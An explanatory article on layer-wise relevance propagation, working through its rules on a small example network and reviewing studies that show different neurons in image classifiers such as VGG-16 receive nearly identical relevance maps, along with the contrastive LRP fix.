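# Why layer-wise relevance propagation struggles to tie individual neurons to specific input features

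## What it means to tie a neuron to an input feature

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network computed on a particular input. An LRP method starts from a single number inside the network, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", and passes it backward from layer to layer, dividing it up on the way, until every pixel of the image has a share. A heatmap of the shares is called a relevance map. Most users start from a class score, but the same procedure works from any neuron. Whether the resulting map shows what that neuron detects depends on what the neuron computes and on what it means for a neuron to "detect" something.

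### How an image classifier computes

VGG-16, an older network that appears often in this literature, is a convenient example. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described its family of networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. VGG-16 takes a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet challenge, a competition built on a large collection of labelled photographs. It has thirteen convolutional layers, five pooling layers and three fully connected layers between its input and output.

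A neuron is one unit in such a layer, and for a given image it computes one number, its activation. It multiplies each activation it receives from the layer below by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the products, and applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a small case in *Neuron Interpretation*. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of −3.018 from the same inputs, and ReLU turns it into zero.

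Each neuron in a convolutional layer of VGG-16 takes its inputs from a 3 × 3 patch of positions, across all the channels of the layer below. Copies of the neuron with identical weights sit at every position of the image, and together they form a channel. The first layer has 64 channels. The last layers have 512, each with a 14 × 14 grid of positions, so one channel holds 196 neurons. Feucht and Bau point out that some researchers call the whole channel a "neuron", while others use the word only for a single position. The narrower sense is safer for relevance maps because a channel can be active in several places at once, while a neuron at a single position has only one activation to explain.

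A max-pooling layer shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In the example from the textbook chapter *Pooling*, a 2 × 2 window holding 0, 1, 3 and 4 becomes a single 4. The layer treats each channel separately and has no weights. A pattern can often move by a pixel without changing the layer's output.

Stacking layers widens the part of the image that can affect a neuron, which is the neuron's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width r as

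r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

where the sum runs over the layers l up to the neuron's own, kₗ is the width of the window in layer l, and s is the step between neighbouring windows in each layer before it. VGG-16 begins with two 3 × 3 convolutions of step 1 and a 2 × 2 pooling of step 2, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 pixels. The next convolution adds four more, because each of its steps now spans two pixels. At the last pooling layer the field is 212 pixels wide, nearly the full width of the photograph. In ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015, it reaches 483, so late neurons in that network can draw on every pixel.

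Pixels within a neuron's receptive field do not all affect its value equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much a neuron's value changes when one pixel changes slightly. They found that the effect falls off from the centre of the field roughly like a bell curve, so the pixels with much influence fill only a fraction of the field. But a receptive field is not enough to identify a neuron, because the 512 neurons at each position in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, one per channel, all have the same one.

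### Which pixels, and which feature

It is easy to confuse the input region that drove a neuron's activation with the visual feature the neuron responds to. The region is a set of pixels in one particular image, whereas the feature is a property that recurs across images, such as a stripe pattern or a dog's ear.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, defined an "explanation" as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision on a given example, and an "interpretation" as the translation of an abstract concept in the network, such as a predicted class, into something a person can make sense of. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, called these the "where" and the "what". Several of the group work on LRP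 and extended it in that paper, which gives some weight to their concession that a map of important regions does not show the user what the model has recognised there.

Suppose that a late neuron in VGG-16 is highly active on a photograph of a dog wearing a dark collar. Suppose too that some flawless method has worked out exactly how much each pixel contributed, and that nearly all of the activation comes from a patch at the dog's neck. The pixel question now has a perfect answer. But the patch contains a piece of dog, a piece of collar, some fur, and an edge where a dark band crosses a lighter surface. Each of these could be what the neuron responds to, and each predicts something different on other photographs:

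| If the neuron responds to | Dog without a collar | Dark collar on a dark table | Sheepskin rug | Dark belt on a pale shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | high | low | low | low |
| collars | low | high | low | low |
| fur | high | low | high | low |
| the edge of a dark band | low | low | low | high |

All four rows predict a high activation that comes from the neck on the original photograph. The list is also incomplete, because the neuron might need fur and a band together, or it might be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features.

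A neuron's activation is a function of the whole image, and an attribution describes how that function produced its value for one image. A sharper map would not close this gap. In the small neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, for example, the third input contributes 0.606 of the total of 0.666 on the inputs given. On an image where the third input was zero, its contribution would also be zero, and even an exact attribution for that image would not reveal the neuron's largest weight.

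Achtibat and colleagues illustrated the same gap with a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For three people of different ages, the relevance maps all highlighted the eye region. According to their further analysis, the network had used different features in that region for each person: large irises to place one among young children, visible eye-white and eyebrows to place another between 25 and 32, and wrinkles around the eyes to place a third above 60.

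The pixel question is still useful. If the map is right, it rules out the grass, the sky and the dog's tail, leaving a shortlist of possible features.

People want to get from the shortlist to a single entry for two main reasons. The first is to audit the model. Montavon and colleagues warned that a classifier can owe its high accuracy to artifacts in its data, and that users in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars need a guarantee that the model relies on the right features. A classifier that recognises dogs by their collars will do well on pictures of pets and badly on strays, but an auditor can't tell from a map that highlights the neck whether the classifier is relying on the collar. The second reason is to understand how a network builds its answer out of parts. In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they labelled "animal on branch" back to lower channels with labels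 like horizontal wood and colourful feathers. This kind of explanation depends on the labels being accurate.

### Four tests of a claimed link

Suppose someone looks at the map of the dog's neck and claims to have found a collar neuron. Four tests apply to this claim. They combine demands from several papers, above all *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), in which Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too much on attractive pictures and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

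The first requirement is specificity, because a map that doesn't depend on the neuron isn't about that neuron. An analyst who computes maps on the same photograph for the supposed collar neuron and for a neuron with a different role should get two different maps. LRP can fail this test. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, ran a common form of LRP from the output neurons of different classes and got nearly identical maps. The maps looked informative because they changed from photograph to photograph.

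*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used a better-known check, replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. The reasoning was that a map useful for debugging a model has to depend on the model's parameters. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that several popular methods had behaved much like an edge detector, whose output looks sensible to people but doesn't depend on the network. But a method can pass this check and still lack specificity, because its maps may depend on the weights in general even if two neurons in the same trained network get the same map.

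The analyst also has to distinguish input that raises the neuron's activation from input that lowers it. A weighted sum can include negative terms, so the collar might raise the neuron by 5 while the fur around it lowers it by 3. A map that marks both areas as relevant, without a sign, can mislead the reader into thinking that fur activates the neuron when it suppresses it. Some LRP rules keep the signs, while others follow only the positive contributions. The problem is worse when the same pixels both raise and lower the activation. If a patch adds 5 along one route through the layers and subtracts 4 along another, its net effect of 1 looks the same as that of a patch with little effect along any route.

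The claim was about collars, so the neuron should also be active on collars in new images, and inactive on the rug and the belt. According to Leavitt and Morcos, pictures of single neurons encourage the assumption that one striking picture is representative of the neuron's behaviour. Recent results suggest that this assumption is often wrong. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make new pictures from verbal descriptions of what a neuron responds to, then measured how reliably the pictures activated the neuron. For one neuron in the network ResNet-18, the photographs with the highest activations had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the generated pictures of coats and 0.26 for those of beards.

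Across the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, descriptions from earlier methods reached average rates between 45% and 58%, while those from the group's own method, SIEVE, reached about 86%. Some of that lead may come from the design, since SIEVE discards descriptions that fail the same kind of check used to score it. The older methods' low figures are more telling because their descriptions drew on many images per neuron, whereas a relevance map draws on one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also found many earlier evaluations of such descriptions lacking, because they used poor metrics or very small samples.

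The last test is to intervene and see whether the predicted effect follows. The analyst can change the feature, say by painting out the collar, and watch the neuron, or change the neuron, say by setting its activation to zero (ablation), and watch the network's output. Leavitt and Morcos showed that the wording of the prediction matters. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is a weak hypothesis, because finding some proves little. A strong one predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are, and includes an alternative, that the network represents curves in a combination of many neurons. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment with a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes, in which removing a single unit associated with snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%.

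None of these tests can replace another. Even if the map of the neck were unique to its neuron and every sign in it were correct, all four candidates in the table would still be possible. New photographs can rule some out, but only if they show one candidate feature without the others. Collars in photographs are nearly always on dogs, so a neuron that responds to dogs will also be active on new pictures of collars. Painting out the collar distinguishes the two features, because the neuron will stay active.

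Interventions can also mislead. Painting out the collar changes the input of every neuron whose receptive field covers the neck, and hundreds of activations may drop along with the one under study, so a successful prediction here is little evidence that the original map was specific. Ablating a neuron may have little effect even if the neuron responds to the feature. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment on a language network in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment, presumably because other neurons carried the same information, though the neuron could still respond to sentiment. Ablation can also have the expected effect when the neuron responds to something else. Removing a unit for snow should reduce accuracy on ski resorts, but so should removing one for pale slopes or for people in ski clothes.

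## How relevance propagation divides a neuron's activity among pixels

The map of the dog's neck came from an imagined, flawless method. In practice, someone has to choose the rules for the backward calculation that produces a relevance map, and different rules can give different maps for the same neuron. A network with two pixels and three neurons is small enough to show this by hand.

Both pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the value 1. Two hidden neurons read them, and a third neuron, n, reads the hidden neurons:

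h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) = 3

n = 2h₁ − h₂ = 3

The task is to divide n's activation of 3 between the two pixels.

### Conservation and the signed rule

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Each neuron j has a relevance Rⱼ and sends a part of it, Rᵢ←ⱼ, to every neuron i that feeds into it. The parts that a neuron sends must add up to its own relevance, and the parts that a neuron receives make up its relevance in turn:

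Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ  and  Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

Every layer therefore has the same total relevance, a property called conservation. In the small network, the two pixel scores must add up to 3.

Conserving relevance is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method could meet it by spreading the score evenly over all the pixels, or by giving everything to the first pixel, without using the weights. Bach and colleagues gave another counterexample, a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This rule would give h₂ a positive share of n, although h₂ lowers n.

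The usual rules therefore follow the forward calculation. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, where xᵢ is its activation and wᵢⱼ the weight between them. Neuron j adds up these contributions and a bias bⱼ, a constant set during training, to get the sum zⱼ. The signed rule, or LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The calculation starts by setting n's relevance to its activation, 3. Neuron h₁ contributed 6 to n and h₂ contributed −3, so they receive relevances of 6/3 · 3 = 6 and −3/3 · 3 = −3. The 6 from h₁ is then split between the two pixels in the ratio 2 to 1, as 4 and 2. The −3 from h₂ is split in the ratio 1 to 2, as −1 and −2. The first pixel ends up with 4 − 1 = 3 and the second with 2 − 2 = 0.

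When neither pixel is negative, substituting the pixels into the formula for n gives 2(2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + 2x₂) = 3x₁. The second pixel cancels out, so it has no effect on n.

None of these neurons has a bias, which would take a share of the relevance. If n had a bias of 1, its activation would be 4, but h₁ and h₂ would still receive 6 and −3, so the pixels would still get 3 in total and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. In general, the inputs of a neuron receive a total of Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ). Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat the bias as an extra input that always has the value 1, so relevance is conserved as long as the bias's share is counted. Bach and colleagues also allowed for spreading the bias's share over the other inputs. The pixel scores then add up to 4, but 1 of that comes from the bias, which would be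 there even if the image were blank.

Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all scheme for max-pooling. In a window that holds 0, 1, 3 and 4, the position with the 4 receives all the relevance and the position with the 3 receives none, even though removing the 4 would only lower the layer's output to 3.

### The signed rule and the gradient

A gradient lists how fast a neuron's value changes when each pixel changes slightly. For n it is (3, 0), the same pair of numbers as the signed map, and this is no accident. On the route from x₁ through h₁ to n, the signed rule computes

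3 · (2 · 3)/3 · (2 · 1)/3 = 2 · 2 · 1 = 4

The activation of h₁ is in the numerator of one step and the denominator of the next, so it cancels. The activation of n cancels with the starting relevance. This leaves the product of the weights along the route times the pixel's value, and summing over all routes gives the gradient times the pixel's value.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that LRP's simplest rule gives exactly the derivatives at the input image, multiplied by the input, if the network's activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, and the rule's denominators include the biases. The max-pooling rule fits this result as well, because only the winning position has a gradient. The proof complicates the original case for LRP, because Bach and colleagues had argued that these derivatives were not useful for their purpose.

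The multiplication does matter. If the first pixel were 2 instead of 1, the gradient would still be (3, 0), but the signed map would be (6, 0), matching n's new activation of 6. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise distinguishes LRP, which redistributes the prediction itself, from a gradient, which measures sensitivity.

The equivalence also depends on the activation function. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the signed rule in effect replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For ReLU the two are equal. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in older networks, outputs about 0.5 at an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50, although the slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the rule failed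 to produce meaningful maps for networks with sigmoids.

Small denominators also worried Bach and colleagues. If a neuron receives 6 and −5.9, the sum is 0.1, and the signed rule multiplies its relevance by 60 for one input and by −59 for the other. Their epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The constant ε absorbs some relevance at every step. With an exaggerated ε of 1, the map of n shrinks from (3, 0) to about (1.7, 0). According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), anyone who only wants numerical stability can compute gradient times input directly, which involves no division. But Samek and colleagues also value ε for pushing the relevance of neurons with weak net contributions towards zero, which removes some of the noise that the signed rule produces in deep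 networks.

### Following only the positive contributions

The positive rule, or z⁺, ignores every contribution that lowers the neuron:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ equals zᵢⱼ when it is positive and zero otherwise, and k runs over all the inputs of j. Only h₁ raises n, so h₁ receives all 3 units of relevance and h₂ receives none. Neuron h₁ then divides its 3 units 2 to 1, so the map of n is (2, 1).

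One third of the relevance has gone to a pixel that n doesn't depend on. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list as a general weakness of LRP that, under some rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance. The rule has some merit, though, because it shows where n's support comes from. The second pixel adds 2 to n through h₁ and subtracts 2 through h₂. The positive map records only the first effect, while the signed map shows each pixel's net effect. Samek and colleagues argue that in a deep stack of convolutional layers, it is hard to work out the separate positive and negative effects of each pixel, and more practical to give relevance to a group of pixels together.

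The alpha-beta rule keeps both kinds of contribution but weights them separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

The terms zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of neuron j's positive and negative contributions. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive rule. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, h₁ receives 4.5 and h₂ receives −1.5. Both hidden neurons have only positive inputs, so the β term doesn't apply in the last step. If they pass on all their relevance in proportion to those inputs, the map becomes (2.5, 0.5), which lies between the other two maps.

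At neuron n, the positive contributions are twice the net sum, so the signed rule is equivalent to using α = 2 and β = 1. At the neuron that received 6 and −5.9, it is equivalent to using α = 60 and β = 59. The alpha-beta rule uses the same α and β for both neurons. This keeps the numbers bounded, but the map no longer shows that one neuron was only mildly suppressed and the other almost silenced.

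Reported values of β need care because Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, which reverses the sign of β. They illustrated conservation with α = β = ½. With those values, h₁ and h₂ would each receive +1.5, so a neuron that lowers n would count as supporting it.

### Where the positive rule comes from

Montavon and colleagues considered the choice between such rules mainly heuristic, and proposed deep Taylor decomposition to put it on a firmer footing. A Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a reference point. Deep Taylor decomposition applies one expansion to each neuron, at a "root point" x̃, a setting of the neuron's inputs at which its relevance would be zero. Each input then receives the slope times its distance from the root:

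Rᵢ←ⱼ = (∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

For n, the slopes are 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, and both inputs are 3. The signed rule corresponds to choosing the origin as the root, where h₁ and h₂ are both zero. The shares are then 2 · 3 = 6 and −1 · 3 = −3. The positive rule corresponds to a root reached by lowering only the inputs that raise n. With h₂ still at 3, n reaches zero when h₁ drops to 1.5, so the shares are 2 · 1.5 = 3 and −1 · 0 = 0.

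Samek and colleagues prefer roots close to the actual activations, because a distant root like the origin is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. The second root is closer, but by construction it keeps h₂ at its actual value, so h₂ would receive no relevance, whatever its weight.

Montavon and colleagues wanted maps without negative scores, and they acknowledged that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. Neuron n violates that assumption, and Ancona and colleagues reported that it also did not hold for the tasks they tested. The derivation also requires biases to be zero or negative, and the positive rule needs inputs that are never negative. Inputs that come from a ReLU meet this condition, but pixel values often don't, so the framework has a separate rule for the first layer that uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take.

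To test the method, Montavon and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network left an average gap of 24.5 between the output and the sum of the pixel scores, while deep Taylor decomposition left a gap of 0.0. This confirms that deep Taylor decomposition conserves relevance, but a map that gave every pixel an equal share of the output would also have left no gap. The maps did put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but so did the squared gradient, which the experiment included for comparison.

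*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) challenged the theory by showing that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to something close to gradient times input, although it was meant to find something more stable than the gradient. The positive rule avoids this because its root moves with the input. In the example, the root value of h₁ is always half of h₂. The rule's greater stability therefore comes from the choice of root, which Taylor's theorem does not determine.

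Two older methods also discard negative signals. Deconvolution sends a signal backward through the weights and sets it to zero wherever it is negative. Guided backpropagation does the same and also blocks the signal at neurons that were inactive. Starting from 1 at n, the signal is 2 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. Both methods drop the −1 and give the pixels (4, 2), the same proportions as the positive rule, but these scores do not add up to n's activation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), from the group that developed LRP, reports that deconvolution maps and plain gradient maps were noisier than LRP maps, and that the gradient maps were close to random on two collections of scene photographs. All of these comparisons used maps of a classifier's output.

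### Activation, relevance and map

LRP attaches several numbers to a hidden neuron, and they are easy to mix up. In the small network they are:

| | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance to n, signed rule | +6 | −3 |
| Relevance to n, positive rule | 3 | 0 |
| Own relevance map (x₁, x₂) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |

The activations are equal, so they can't show which of the two neurons matters more to n. Relevance can, but it describes a neuron's part in producing some other value. Suppose a fourth neuron computed 2h₂ − h₁. Its value on this image would also be 3, but under the signed rule the relevances would swap, with −3 for h₁ and +6 for h₂, even though neither hidden neuron had changed.

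To get h₁'s own map, the analyst starts the backward calculation at h₁ instead of n, with its activation of 3. The result is (2, 1) under both the signed and the positive rule, because h₁ has no negative inputs. The signed map of n is a weighted sum of the maps one layer down, where each weight is a hidden neuron's relevance divided by its activation:

(6/3) · (2, 1) + (−3/3) · (1, 2) = (3, 0)

Under the positive rule the weights are 1 and 0, so n's map is the same as h₁'s. An analyst who saw only these maps could not tell the two neurons apart, although they compute different things. If the second pixel rises from 1 to 2, h₁ rises from 3 to 4 but n stays at 3.

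### Starting from a hidden neuron

To apply LRP to a hidden neuron, an analyst sets the neuron's relevance to its activation and the relevance of every other neuron in the layer to zero. This differs from passing an output's relevance back through one chosen channel. But Bach and colleagues designed LRP to explain a classifier's decision, and they contrasted it with work on finding the stimuli that most strongly activate a particular neuron.

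The reasoning behind layer-wise relevance propagation assumes a classifier whose score is positive when the object is present, negative when it is absent, and zero when the classifier is most uncertain. This assumption doesn't carry over to a hidden neuron with a ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative sum, however large. A neuron that computed ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂) would get a sum of −3 and an activation of zero, which leaves no relevance to distribute and produces a blank map. If the analyst started from the −3 instead, the signed rule would give (0, −3), correctly attributing the negative sum to the second pixel. But most relevance maps start from an activation, so they cannot show what kept a neuron inactive.

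A class score also has a label, so Samek and colleagues could check that a map for "rooster" highlighted the head and the comb. A hidden neuron has no label, so the analyst can't make even that weak check and has to run the tests of specificity and intervention on the neuron itself.

Good results for class scores don't show that the method works for individual neurons, because the two calculations may use different rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs a justification. Samek and colleagues, for instance, used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the positive rule in the convolutional layers below. With the same rules, a calculation that starts from a neuron in a convolutional layer skips the fully connected layers, so it never uses the epsilon rule and passes relevance only along positive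 contributions.

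## The finding that different neurons receive almost the same map

In the two-pixel network, n and h₁ had the same positive map although they computed different functions. Researchers found the same problem in real image classifiers, first with deconvolution. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which pattern in an image had caused a single activation. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and sent the remaining signal back to the pixels.

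The method was applied to images that excited the neuron strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi pointed out in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) that such an image is already representative of the neuron before anyone computes a map. If the images that most excite a neuron all show dogs' faces, a method that merely outlines the main object will produce a dog's face, and the map will seem to show what the neuron responds to.

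Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore kept the image fixed and changed the neuron. They used a photograph of a house and AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The backward calculation depends on the neuron it starts from and on a record of the forward pass (which neurons were active, and which position had the largest value in each pooling window). They kept the record the same and started from the most active neuron in a layer, then from a randomly chosen neuron, then from a random positive mixture of all the layer's neurons. They did this at the last pooling layer and the output layer, using deconvolution, the plain gradient, and a hybrid of the two that resembles guided backpropagation.

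The maps barely differed, particularly in the deeper layer. The mixture is the most informative case, because it doesn't represent any particular feature and still gave almost the same map as the most active neuron.

The gradient and the hybrid highlighted whatever foreground object was in the image, whereas deconvolution gave a nearly uniform response when it started from very deep neurons. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this on 4,276 photographs with hand-marked foreground objects, passing each map to a standard program for cutting out objects. With AlexNet, the average overlap between the cut-out and the true object was 57% for the gradient, 56% for the hybrid and 48% for deconvolution. A blob that was the same for every photograph got 46%. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes AlexNet had trained on, so for many photographs it had no output neuron for the marked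 object.

The maps therefore locate objects fairly well but describe individual neurons poorly. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the similarity between neurons' maps by eye, and none of their three methods was LRP. The gradient result is somewhat relevant to LRP because, in a ReLU network, the signed rule amounts to multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value. It is less relevant to the positive rule.

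### The same check with LRP

Two years later, Gu and colleagues ran a similar check on LRP with AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet. They used the positive rule in every convolutional and fully connected layer except the first, where they used the rule based on the lowest and highest pixel values. Max-pooling layers passed all the relevance to the largest input, and average-pooling layers split it evenly among the inputs. The calculation skipped biases and normalisation layers.

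Four maps were computed for each photograph. Three each started from one of the three highest-scoring classes, and the fourth started from ten classes at once, drawn at random from the top hundred so that the score to be divided was positive. All four maps were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each showed both animals.

The maps differed in sharpness across networks. AlexNet's were blurry, and VGG-16's were sharper than GoogLeNet's, a difference Gu and colleagues attribute to GoogLeNet's average-pooling layers. But the sharper maps still showed both animals, so they were no more specific to the zebra.

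The experiment on hidden neurons used VGG-16's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons. Each neuron's receptive field is the whole image, so receptive fields could not explain any difference between their maps. Gu and colleagues took one photograph, full of toy animals, that the network classified as "toyshop", and ran LRP from each of eight neurons that were active on it. The eight maps were almost identical.

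These near-identical maps fail the specificity test on individual hidden neurons, the test that matters to an analyst looking for a lion neuron or a collar neuron. The result applies to only one set of rules, because Gu and colleagues did not repeat the test with the signed rule or the alpha-beta rule. Much like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they attribute the similarity to the record of the forward pass, which is the same whichever neuron the calculation starts from.

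### Subtracting the map of an opposite

Gu and colleagues noticed that the pixels that mattered for a class did get slightly more relevance in that class's map than in the maps of other classes. The difference was hard to see because strong edges dominated every map. Their remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts what the maps have in common:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_opposite)

R is the neuron's ordinary relevance map, and R_opposite is the map of an artificial neuron that represents the opposite concept, such as "non-zebra". Both calculations start from the same score. The final step replaces negative values with zero.

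Gu and colleagues built the opposite in two ways. The first spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other output classes and runs LRP backward from those. The second keeps the zebra neuron but reverses the sign of every weight that leads into it, an idea they took from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016).

Only the second version, which reverses the weights, works for hidden neurons. The other 999 classes are a reasonable stand-in for "not a zebra" because the network is trained to treat classes as alternatives. But two neurons in a hidden layer may respond to the same tiger, in which case the "opposite" of one would include the other. Reversing the weights avoids this problem because it involves no other neuron in the layer.

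In the two-pixel network, the second version removes the second pixel, which has no effect on neuron n, from the map. Neuron n computes 2h₁ − h₂ and has an activation of 3, and its positive map is (2, 1). Its opposite has weights −2 and +1, so the positive rule sends all 3 units to h₂, which divides them between the pixels as (1, 2). Subtracting this map from the positive map gives (1, −1), and setting the negative value to zero leaves (1, 0).

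The contrastive map also no longer adds up to the neuron's activation. The two maps it compares have the same total, so their differences add up to zero, and the last step discards a negative part as large as the positive part it keeps. In the example, the map adds up to 1, although n's activation is 3.

A bigger worry is that the opposite receives the full score however weakly its inputs suppress the neuron. Suppose the weight from h₂ to n were −0.1 instead of −1. The neuron would then compute 3.9x₁ + 1.8x₂, and nearly a third of its activation of 5.7 would come from the second pixel. Its positive map would be (3.8, 1.9), which is about right. The opposite would still assign the full score to h₂, giving (1.9, 3.8), so the contrastive map would be (1.9, 0), which again omits the second pixel, this time wrongly. A contrastive map can therefore show where a neuron differs from its opposite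 while leaving out pixels that the neuron depends on.

The first version has a related weakness. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) showed in a small worked example that the penalties from two other classes could cut a hidden neuron's relevance to zero, so that the relevance ended up on the wrong input.

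### Eight neurons and a shelf of toys

On the toyshop photograph, contrastive LRP with reversed weights separated most of the eight neurons. Six of the maps each highlighted something different: the lion, the gorilla, the monkey, the elephant's eye, the bird and the panda. The other two both highlighted the tiger.

To check these maps, Gu and colleagues found the highest point in each one and replaced the 9 × 9 pixels around it with the average colours at that position across the dataset. Each patch covers less than 0.2% of a 224 × 224 image. They then ran the altered image through the network and recorded how all eight activations changed. Each neuron's activation dropped significantly when its own patch was replaced, and some neurons became inactive. For most patches, the largest drop was in the neuron whose map had selected the patch. Some of the other activations went up.

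This is better evidence than the pictures because it is an intervention, and the patches serve as controls for one another. If each patch had only damaged the image in general, we would not expect the lion patch to affect the lion neuron most. Gu and colleagues reported no comparison with patches chosen by ordinary LRP or at random. Ordinary LRP would probably have done badly, since its eight nearly identical maps should peak in nearly the same place, but a random patch would have given a baseline for the size of the drops.

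The two tiger neurons add little to the evidence because their maps selected the same patch. The two interventions were therefore identical and had to produce the same changes in all eight activations. Gu and colleagues also found that many active neurons in the layer shared a contrastive map. These neurons may depend on the same part of the photograph, or the method may be unable to distinguish them. Researchers could test this by altering smaller pieces of the tiger and checking whether the two neurons ever respond differently.

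The displayed test covers eight of 4,096 neurons on one photograph, and the paper doesn't give a rule for choosing the eight. Gu and colleagues report similar results for other neurons and patch sizes but don't give figures. The test also identifies only regions of the photograph, not the visual features the neurons respond to.

### What the larger tests measured

Gu and colleagues also compared the methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using class scores only. They left out GoogLeNet because the padding at the edges of its layers distorted its maps.

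One comparison was a pointing game, which kept the strongest part of each map, up to a chosen share of its total, and counted a hit if that part fell inside a box around the labelled object. Both contrastive versions did consistently better than ordinary LRP, but guided backpropagation beat them on VGG-16 at some settings. The game is a weak test of specificity because, in a photograph with one prominent object, a map that highlights whatever is in the foreground will score a hit whichever class it started from.

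The other comparison used patches again. For each image they replaced the 9 × 9 patch around the highest point of the map for the correct class and measured how far that class's activation fell. The average drops were:

| How the patch was chosen | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
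| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On AlexNet, the contrastive patches lowered the score by 25% to 29% more than the LRP patches did. On VGG-16, the network in the toyshop test, the difference was only 4% to 5%, and guided backpropagation did much better than all the other methods. Gu and colleagues treated that result as a special case that arises when only the highest point counts.

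A simpler reason not to read the table as a ranking of specificity is that it records only the effect on the correct class. A patch over the most important part of the foreground object may lower the scores of many classes together, so a method that always found such patches would do very well here even if it produced the same map for every class. The toyshop test was tiny, but it was more informative about specificity because it recorded the effect of every patch on all eight neurons.

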